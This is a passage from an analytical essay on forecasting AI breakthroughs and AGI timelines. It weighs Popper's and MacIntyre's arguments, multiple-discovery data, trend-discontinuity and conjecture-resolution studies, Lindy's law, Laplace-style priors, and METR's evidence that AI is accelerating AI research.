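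Researchers will be able to score more forecasts in future because forecasters now word them more precisely. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions about AI with deadlines between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had a definite answer. Participants in a tournament with such short deadlines find out whether they were wrong while they can still adjust their methods, although the tournament can't test a thirty-year forecast.

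## Why the date of a new idea is hard to forecast

Many of the people who got their dates wrong were careful and well informed, so lack of skill can't be the only cause. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. If his proof covers when new ideas will arrive as well as what they will be, a forecast that depends on an idea nobody has had yet is worth very little.

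### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course, as he thought Marx had tried to do. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
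3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that resembles theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Popper defended it by saying that we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. If a physicist could derive next year's theory from what she knows now, she would already have the theory, so it wouldn't be next year's. He claimed that no scientific predictor, including a machine, can predict its own future results.

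Popper's conclusion about history doesn't rule out all prediction, since he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, mentions a defense of Marx, that he described tendencies and not inevitable outcomes. Most AI forecasts are also conditional and come with probabilities, so they aren't historicism in Popper's sense. His claim about knowledge still applies to forecasts that depend on a discovery.

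The claim is about what predictors will discover for themselves, so one person can still predict what another will learn. A teacher knows roughly what her pupils will know by June, and a company that has tested a secret design can predict its own announcement. Both already have the knowledge in question, but nobody has it when the idea is yet to be discovered.

### The wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the problem with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub. In doing so he invents the wheel, so its invention is no longer in the future. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because making the prediction requires stating the concept.

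The story works because the wheel is easy to build once somebody has thought of it. Leo Szilard described a nuclear chain reaction nine years before anyone ran a reactor, and in those years people could discuss when one would run. MacIntyre's argument applies until somebody has the concept. After that, forecasting the date is an engineering problem, possibly a hard one.

### What a forecaster can still predict

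The man in the story could have predicted instead that within a century somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. This prediction describes a problem but not its solution, so he could make it without inventing anything. He could also have had some evidence for it, such as how many people spent their days hauling stones and how often they had found better ways before. Likewise, a mathematician in 1990 could have bet, without knowing how to do it, that somebody would prove Fermat's Last Theorem within 50 years, and would have won when Andrew Wiles finished a proof in 1994.

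Popper and MacIntyre therefore don't show that dates are unpredictable. A forecaster can give a probability that some machine will pass an agreed test of deep comprehension by 2046, even if she can't say how the machine will work.

An engineer can estimate when a bridge will open by listing the remaining steps and adding up the time each will take. Nobody can list the steps that lead to an unknown idea, so a forecaster has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long similar problems have stayed open. Some problems can't be stated in advance. In 1850 nobody could have asked when physicists would split the atomic nucleus, because nobody knew that atoms had one. Similarly, if comprehension needs an ability that no one has yet described, the agreed test may leave it out.

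### Discoveries made more than once

The sociologist Robert Merton argued that new ideas don't depend entirely on rare geniuses. If they did, indirect evidence would help very little in forecasting them. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. His evidence was that people working separately often discover the same thing, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases in 1922. Merton had found more than 260 by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). He also noted that people had been independently recognizing this pattern for well over a century.

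A good example from machine learning is backpropagation, the method that nearly all neural networks use to learn. It works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. In the mid-1980s, David Parker, Yann LeCun, and a group that included Geoffrey Hinton rediscovered the method.

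Merton went further and held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that only one person ever made. One of his better reasons, described in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished and other scientists later made them independently. Merton's general claim is hard to test, though, because researchers stop looking for something once they read that somebody has found it. He still thought that one great scientist does the work of many lesser ones, so she may bring a discovery forward by years even if it would have come without her.

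Lists of examples also can't show how common multiple discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* instead uses studies that cover a whole field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5 percent. A study of structural biologists, who register nearly every protein structure they work out, found that separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 percent of cases. The rate for patents was far lower, at 0.02 percent. American officials issued 1,329 rulings on competing claims to an invention over a period with about 6.3 million successful applications.

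Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance that nobody publishes it in that time is 12 percent.

The higher figure is probably closer for ideas that everyone knows to be valuable. In the main protein data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. This helps explain why Lemley reported in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Clancy thinks ideas are most likely to go undiscovered when their importance is clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

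Thousands of well-paid researchers are trying to make AI generalise better, but few of them may pursue the particular idea that solves the problem if it looks unimportant at first or comes from a field that most of them don't follow. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stumped by a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. When American and Soviet mathematicians began to talk freely around 1990, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

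Merton's theory is also more useful for forecasting whether an idea will come than when. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, the writer Brian Potter notes that the knowledge behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined it. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, had the same idea at about the same time as Townes. This suggests that something else they needed had only recently become available, perhaps the microwave equipment and experience that physicists gained from wartime radar. That explanation is easy to propose now, but a forecaster in 1930 would have had to know that radar was the missing ingredient. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* warns that people who look back on a chain of coincidences tend to decide that the discovery must have been "in the air".

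Money and attention can't always make up for missing knowledge. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, sailors badly needed a way to find their longitude, and Newton's theory of the moon's motion seemed to offer one. But astronomers' measurements weren't accurate enough, and the theory needed further mathematics and much empirical adjustment before it gave usable results. AI companies' spending is therefore a reason to expect faster progress, but not to expect an idea by a particular year.

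### Nobody knows how many ideas are missing

Demis Hassabis has said that AI may need one or two more breakthroughs. Any such count is based only on the gaps people can already see, and solving one problem often reveals another.

Computer vision shows how far off a count of what is still needed can be. In July 1966 Seymour Papert, at MIT, proposed that students spend the summer building a significant part of a system that could recognise objects. Programs took more than 40 years to recognise objects well in ordinary photographs. AlexNet, the network that did much to bring this about in 2012, needed backpropagation, a design that looks for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs, few of which anyone would have listed as requirements in 1966.

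AlexNet had eight layers that learned, and researchers then tried adding more. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the pictures it was trained on. They fixed this by adding connections that let data skip past layers, which transformers now use too. Someone listing the ideas image recognition still needed in 2012 could hardly have included this one, because the problem appeared only when people built deeper networks.

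### Ideas that come before the hardware

An idea can also exist for decades before it is much use. Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation and, 26 years later, the AlexNet paper. In between, the method worked on small problems, such as reading handwritten digits on cheques. It couldn't compete with other methods on ordinary photographs until researchers had enough photographs and chips fast enough to train on them.

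The wait for looped transformers was shorter, from the Universal Transformer in 2018 to Z.ai's flagship model in November 2026. The delay came partly from the loops' instability and partly from competition with ordinary transformers, which kept improving.

So the idea that brings deep comprehension, if one is needed, may already be in print. MacIntyre's argument wouldn't apply to it, because people could already describe it. A forecaster would still have to pick it out from an enormous number of published ideas, most of which will never matter. If she did, she might be able to estimate its date fairly easily, because computing power grows much more steadily than new ideas arrive.

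### The transformer as a translation program

In 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer as a better way to translate. Their paper, "Attention Is All You Need", reported that it beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by about two points on a standard 100-point scale and was quicker to train. They also tested it on analysing the grammar of sentences, and said they planned to try it on images, audio and video. But nothing in the paper suggests they foresaw that it would lead to programs that write software and pass medical exams.

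A forecaster who read the transformer paper in 2017 would have seen a modest gain on one task. The transformer's greater advantage over the LSTM, that it improves faster with compute, became clear only about three years later, after other people had trained much larger models. A forecast such as "a major new architecture will appear by 2030" is therefore difficult to score, because it might come true several years before anyone notices. Altman bets that another architecture as important as the transformer exists, and it could already have been published.

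### Progress that doesn't show

A method can improve for years before it has any effect on the record it will eventually break. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when two British airmen flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903. Those improvements didn't affect the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, so 16 years of progress appeared in the record all at once.

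Neural networks went through something similar. The ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, began in 2010, and its first two winners used other methods. Anyone who followed only the winning scores would have learned nothing about neural networks until AlexNet won in 2012. But there was evidence elsewhere by 2011, when a Swiss group's network did better than people at recognising traffic signs.

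Grace thinks people could have predicted one of these jumps. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have worked out that the first missile to reach another continent would break the speed record by a huge margin, as one did in 1957. A forecaster watching for a rival to the transformer should therefore track the rival's own results from year to year, even while they are worse than the transformer's. This doesn't help with a system that does nothing useful until its last part is in place, because it has no earlier results to track.

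### How often trends jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020, tried to measure how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends. The researchers picked 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, such as ship sizes, bridge spans and the speed of messages. They extended each trend from its earlier data and measured a jump by how many years ahead of the trend it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, reaching 800 five years later would be 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years.

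They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. Many were in trends so patchy or irregular that a jump wasn't very surprising. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The table shows some of these and two results from AI.

| Event | What improved | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | size of ships | about 400 years |
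| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | about 2,100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | errors in labelling images | less than 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | playing strength | no jump over 10 years |

On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century's progress, or about 2 percent over 20 years. This estimate is rough. It is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends with jumps, but too low for a fast-moving field, because some of the trends include thousands of years with hardly any progress. Clear jumps of this size made up 1.4 percent of new data points.

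The study also shows that whether progress appears to jump can depend on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Features that weren't a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, jumped more often than measures of how well the product did its job. A single AI benchmark may likewise jump when a broad index doesn't.

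Jumps in progress often don't coincide with new ideas. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel decided to build an enormous one. The transformer was a new idea, but its estimated gain over the LSTM equals only three or four years of growth in training compute, well under the ten years that AI Impacts required for a jump. The AI results in the table are weak evidence, because the ImageNet trend before AlexNet covered only two years, and a field that already improves very quickly needs an extraordinary advance to get ten years ahead of its trend.

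The most important pattern for forecasts is that sharp changes in the speed of growth usually coincided with jumps. Such changes occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump of 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Physicists had believed since the 1950s that theory ruled out superconductors more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but the new one worked above 90. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that somebody should check. If it is real, a forecaster who sees a large, unexplained jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a pause while the trend catches up.

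### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are a better match for the forecaster's problem, because each one poses a question that some unknown idea may answer. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, another AI Impacts study, used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014. It recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled, with statuses updated in 2020.

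Averaging only the settled conjectures would make the wait look too short, because the hardest ones are still open. To avoid this, the researchers used a standard method from medical statistics. Each time a conjecture was settled after some number of years, the method takes all the conjectures known to have stayed open at least that long and calculates the share that remained open afterwards. Multiplying the shares up to a given number of years gives the proportion still open after that long. Unsettled conjectures are included for as long as they are known to have been open.

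The result closely fits a curve that halves every 117 years. If n is the number of years since somebody posed the conjecture, then:

share still open = 2^(−n/117)

Wikipedia's conjectures aren't a fair sample. People may forget old conjectures that nobody settled, which makes the wait look shorter than it was, or remember the hardest ones best, which makes it look longer. Bergal suggests using the figure for AI only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble those in mathematics. One difference is that AI has far more researchers and funding than a typical conjecture.

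The rate in mathematics may also be changing. Scientific American reported that language models had helped with some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by finding existing results, but in at least two cases by producing an original proof with little human input. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026 models had solved more than half of First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own research. A half-life calculated in 2020 may soon be far too long. AI may not speed up the search for a new architecture as much, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing an architecture can require an expensive training run.

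### Why nothing is overdue

The curve for conjectures has a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being settled in any given year, however old it is. A conjecture posed in 1900 and still open has the same chance of being solved in the next 20 years as one posed yesterday, about 11 percent.

Statisticians call such a waiting time memoryless. If the chance of success each year is q, the chance of still waiting after n years is (1 − q)^n. For somebody who has already waited n years, the chance of waiting another m is:

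(1 − q)^(n+m) / (1 − q)^n = (1 − q)^m

Someone rolling a die until she gets a six has a one in six chance on each roll, even after ten failures. If conceptual advances in AI arrive like this, the years already spent waiting don't change the chance of one arriving next year. We therefore can't infer from the date of the last one, 2017, that another is due or that the field must now wait.

Unlike the die's odds, q is unknown for a new idea, so a long wait is evidence that q is low, not that the idea is "overdue". Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 10 percent chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 1 percent chance. Her estimate for the coming year should start at 5.5 percent. If 20 years pass without a solution, the probability that the problem is easy falls to about 13 percent, and her estimate for the next year should fall to about 2 percent.

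The chance can also rise as more people join the search or computers become fast enough to test ideas that were once impractical. Researchers have been trying to make machines form concepts since the 1950s, but most of the effort and nearly all of the compute came in the last 15 years. It is reasonable to expect more from the next 20 years than from the 20 after the Dartmouth conference because far more people are now working with much better equipment, not because 70 years have passed.

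### Which leaps these arguments cover

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply to a leap only if it is a conceptual advance that nobody has thought of yet. The memoryless wait and the difficulty of counting missing ideas also mainly concern such advances.

A change in how fast performance improves with compute is only partly predictable. If the change comes from a new idea, as it did with the transformer, nobody can describe it until someone has the idea. After that, researchers can measure the scaling exponent on small models and estimate what larger ones will gain, as Chen and colleagues did with models that deepen during training.

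Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments don't rule out predicting a jump in a measured score. Such jumps are hard to predict for other reasons, such as pass-or-fail scoring or an improvement that goes unnoticed until it crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 surprised many people, but no one has shown that it needed an idea that didn't exist when the test came out.

A forecaster who expects existing methods to be enough can therefore leave Popper aside and study the trends. If she thinks an idea is missing, she can still estimate the probability that somebody will find it by 2046, but she has to base her estimate on how often people have solved comparable problems. Her choice of problems may change the answer more than any calculation.

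## How forecasters estimate dates all the same

Even without knowing the steps to an undiscovered idea, a forecaster can ask how long such ideas usually take to discover. In 2026 Scott Alexander based an estimate on little more than the age of the transformer.

### The next idea as big as the transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI need not be far away even if language models can never become AGI. Critics such as LeCun accept neural networks and deep learning, but think the field went wrong with transformers and language models. On their view, AGI may need one more idea as important as the transformer, which was then nine years old. Alexander estimates a median wait of nine more years for such an idea, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three.

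He gets these figures from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another of his essays, explains it with geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, because that would mean she had arrived in the last hour of a very long cycle. If she knows only that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

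The calculation takes a few lines. Let T be the whole time between one paradigm and the next, and a the part of it that has already passed. If today is a random moment in that gap, a/T is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than t only if T is greater than a + t, which is the same as a/T being less than a/(a + t). So:

P(wait over t) = a/(a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years for a new paradigm is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so the chance that it comes sooner is one in four. The chance of waiting more than 20 years is 9/29, or 31 percent, so the chance of a new paradigm by 2046 is 69 percent. The rule also gives a 9 percent chance of waiting more than 90 years.

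Alexander repeats the calculation for a bigger advance, one as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The median wait is then 16 years, with a 25 percent chance of success within about five years and a 56 percent chance within 20.

The time already spent waiting is evidence only of how often new paradigms come, and doesn't make the next one overdue. Nine years without one suggests that they are fairly frequent, whereas 90 years would suggest that they are rare.

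### The wait for the goal itself

Forecasters can also use an older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, counting from when people first tried to build a thinking machine. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen on every previous day. His answer assumes that, before any observations, the daily chance is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. For a project that has failed N times in a row, his rule gives the next attempt a 1/(N + 2) chance of success.

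If each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 counts as one attempt, AI has had 70 failures by 2026, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance of failing for 20 more years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91, or 78 percent, so the chance of success by 2046 is 22 percent.

This is Alexander's formula with 71 in place of 9. The two results differ because Alexander estimates when somebody will find a new paradigm, while Laplace's rule gives a date for AGI itself. A new paradigm could arrive in 2031 and still not lead to AGI. Averaging 69 percent and 22 percent, or treating them as the optimist's and pessimist's answers to the same question, would therefore be a mistake.

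Laplace's rule gives implausibly high chances of early success when applied to AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, points out that it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Counting months instead of years would raise the ten-year figure to 99 percent, even though the project is the same.

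Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a lower "first-trial probability", the chance of success one would have assigned to the first year of research before it began. He bases it on comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His central value is 1/300, which implies an even chance of success in the first 299 years. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n). The chance of failure from 2026 to 2046 is then 369/389, so the chance of AGI in that period is about 5 percent.

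| Calculation | Event | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, 9 years so far | an idea as big as the transformer | 53% | 69% | 77% |
| Lindy's law, 16 years so far | an idea as big as deep learning | 38% | 56% | 65% |
| Laplace's rule, 70 years so far | AGI | 12% | 22% | 30% |
| Davidson's rule, first year 1/300 | AGI | 3% | 5% | 8% |

Davidson's 5 percent came from one version of his estimate. In others, he counted attempts by how much work researchers had done and how much computing power they had used, both of which were growing fast. Combining these versions, he gave AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply.

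A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on LessWrong called the framework useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. Davidson replies, in effect, that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the amount of effort AGI might take. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but 1/300 is still a guess. He says reasonable people could choose a number three times higher or lower.

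A more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately uses only the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet and leaves out all evidence about how close today's systems are. His figure is a starting point that forecasters have to adjust for what they know, including the many developments since March 2021, and the framework provides no way to work out the size of that adjustment.

### When more than one idea is missing

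Whether one breakthrough is missing or two, the range that Hassabis gave, matters a lot over 20 years.

Suppose ideas as big as the transformer arrive at random, on average once every nine years. The expected number in 20 years is then 20/9, or about 2.2. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random arrivals, gives an 11 percent chance of none, a 24 percent chance of exactly one and a 27 percent chance of exactly two. The chance of at least one is therefore 89 percent, of at least two 65 percent, and of at least three 38 percent.

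The 89 percent is higher than Alexander's 69 because this calculation takes the rate of one idea per nine years as certain. His rule treats the rate as unknown. One way of modelling that uncertainty reproduces his 69 percent exactly, and it gives 0.69² for two ideas and 0.69³ for three:

| New ideas required | Chance by 2046 if the rate is certain | Chance by 2046 if the rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|
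| one | 89% | 69% |
| two | 65% | 48% |
| three | 38% | 33% |

The chances in the second column fall more slowly because an early success is a sign that ideas are coming quickly, which makes further successes more likely.

Both columns include any idea of the right size, even one that only saves compute. If only one idea in four supplies the missing ability, such ideas arrive about once every 36 years, and the chance of at least one by 2046 falls from 89 to 43 percent.

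Davidson got an apparently opposite result, in which requiring more achievements raised the probability of AGI by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, he put it at 4.2 percent if AGI requires one achievement and 6.9 percent if it requires a hundred. He kept the chance of success in the first century of research the same in both cases. A project with many parts is very unlikely to succeed in its first few decades, which are already over, so more of the probability falls in the decades to come. His model also assumes nothing about how many parts are finished, so a forecaster who believes that three ideas are definitely still missing should lower her estimate.

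### When to start the clock

Alexander lists as landmarks neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. The estimated chance of another big idea within 20 years depends on which landmark one treats as the last. It is 91 percent if one counts from chain of thought, which is two years old, and about 22 percent if one counts from neural networks.

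He has a good reason to choose 2017, since the critics he is answering think the field went wrong then. But the list omits backpropagation, and a longer list would have shorter gaps. People also remember recent ideas better than old ones, and some recent ones will look less important in 2046.

Lindy's law would have produced a poor forecast in 2009. By Alexander's dates, the last landmark was then 42 years old, so the law would have put the median wait for the next at 42 years and the chance of one within a year at about 2 percent. Deep learning came the following year. One such surprise doesn't refute the law, which allows for unlikely events, but it shows that the law leaves out most of what people could have known at the time, such as how fast graphics chips were improving.

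The formula also assumes that the forecaster is asking at a random moment, but people ask about AI much more when it is doing well. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* concludes from this that AI is probably near, because if the number of people interested in its date keeps doubling until it arrives, half of all those people will live within one doubling of its arrival. The same reasoning would have misled forecasters during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s, when interest was also growing quickly.

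### More researchers and harder ideas

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people than a year in 2017 did, so it should perhaps count for more. If the amount of research grows by 10 percent a year throughout, the next 20 years would contain about ten times as much research as the nine since the transformer. Using amounts of research instead of years in Alexander's formula raises the chance of a new paradigm by 2046 from 69 to 91 percent. Davidson found a similar effect when he counted researchers' work instead of calendar years, which raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. Counting computing power raised it to 15 percent.

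But each new idea may take more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that the regular doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so progress stayed steady only because the number of researchers kept growing.

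Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays about the same. Because AI research is growing unusually fast, he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. That is plausible for the next few years but less so for the 2040s, since spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate for 20 years. If the number of researchers levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, the gaps between advances will lengthen.

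He also has to account for the delay between an idea and its use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says that developers spent most of that time scaling up and that the computing power now exists. Even if he is wrong, a five-year delay lowers the 20-year estimate only from 69 percent to about 63. The idea would have to arrive by 2041, and the chance of that is 15/24.

His estimate is harder to reconcile with another part of his essay, where he writes that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have. But if laboratories aren't pursuing new paradigms now, the years in which scaling works shouldn't count as full years of searching. A few months would be enough only if one of the existing proposals is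 right.

### Research done with AI

All these calculations become less reliable if AI systems do part of the research. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

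The figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

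There are several reasons to be careful with this estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the earlier rate may have been unusually low and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

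"Twice as fast" is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each point represents an equal improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. If a rise from 155 to 160 on the index is a smaller real gain than a rise from 125 to 130, scores can accelerate while ability doesn't. The reverse is possible too.

Anthropic's employees made a much larger claim in informal polls, saying that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it needn't conflict with a doubling for the whole company. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster, the total would go only about twice as fast, because the other 45 percent would take as long as before.

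A forecaster who thinks an idea is missing needs to know whether that remaining work includes having the idea. OpenAI's published figures for its own staff suggest that it does. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of such tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The agents did well at monitoring training runs, with a 79 percent success rate, but were weak at planning experiments and at research judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes METR's similar conclusion about his company, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

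AI may still help people find a new idea sooner, even if it doesn't come up with the idea itself. OpenAI found that its researchers could now build an experimental tool in one day instead of several, so they could try more of their own ideas. If that doubled the rate at which people find paradigms, the next 20 years would count as 40 in Alexander's formula, and the chance would rise from 69 to 82 percent (40/49). If it only made familiar ideas faster to test, the chance would stay the same. The effect over the next few years is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

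Many readers of METR's report shortened their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Genewein and colleagues caution that self-reinforcing growth usually meets friction and levels off, and that nobody knows where this would happen in AI research. Davidson published an article on the same question in September 2026. Its title, listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, says that a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

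Companies might also choose to slow down, and no formula for waiting times accounts for such decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Donald Trump and the head of Nvidia did not.

### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasters who expect existing methods to be enough mostly extend a trend, most often the trend in METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers time skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time and find where it crosses 50 percent (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

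METR (2026) lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the previous set of tasks. Switching to the new set raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. METR corrected its method again in March and cut some recent values by up to 20 percent.

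The measurements then reached a ceiling. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements of longer horizons were unreliable. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, too few hard ones remain to show where its success rate falls to 50 percent.

On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of these tasks would take people so long that METR estimated the time. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

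If a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, going from week-long to year-long tasks is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach year-long tasks after 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the slower rate that METR measured over the whole period since 2019, about 196 days per doubling, the date would be late 2029. If the true horizon today were only a tenth as long, the faster trend would take about a year more. The date therefore depends much less on measurement errors than on whether the trend continues at all and whether the tasks resemble real work.

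People who predicted an early slowdown have done badly so far. Alexander describes a team from Wharton who fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and expected progress to level off. The next model was well above their curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from the beginning of that year, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning had started from a small share of computing budgets and could grow unusually fast only until that share became large. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. But the argument is sound, and 2027 will be a better test of it. Lindy's law, which Alexander also applies to the trend itself, gives a 22 percent chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years.

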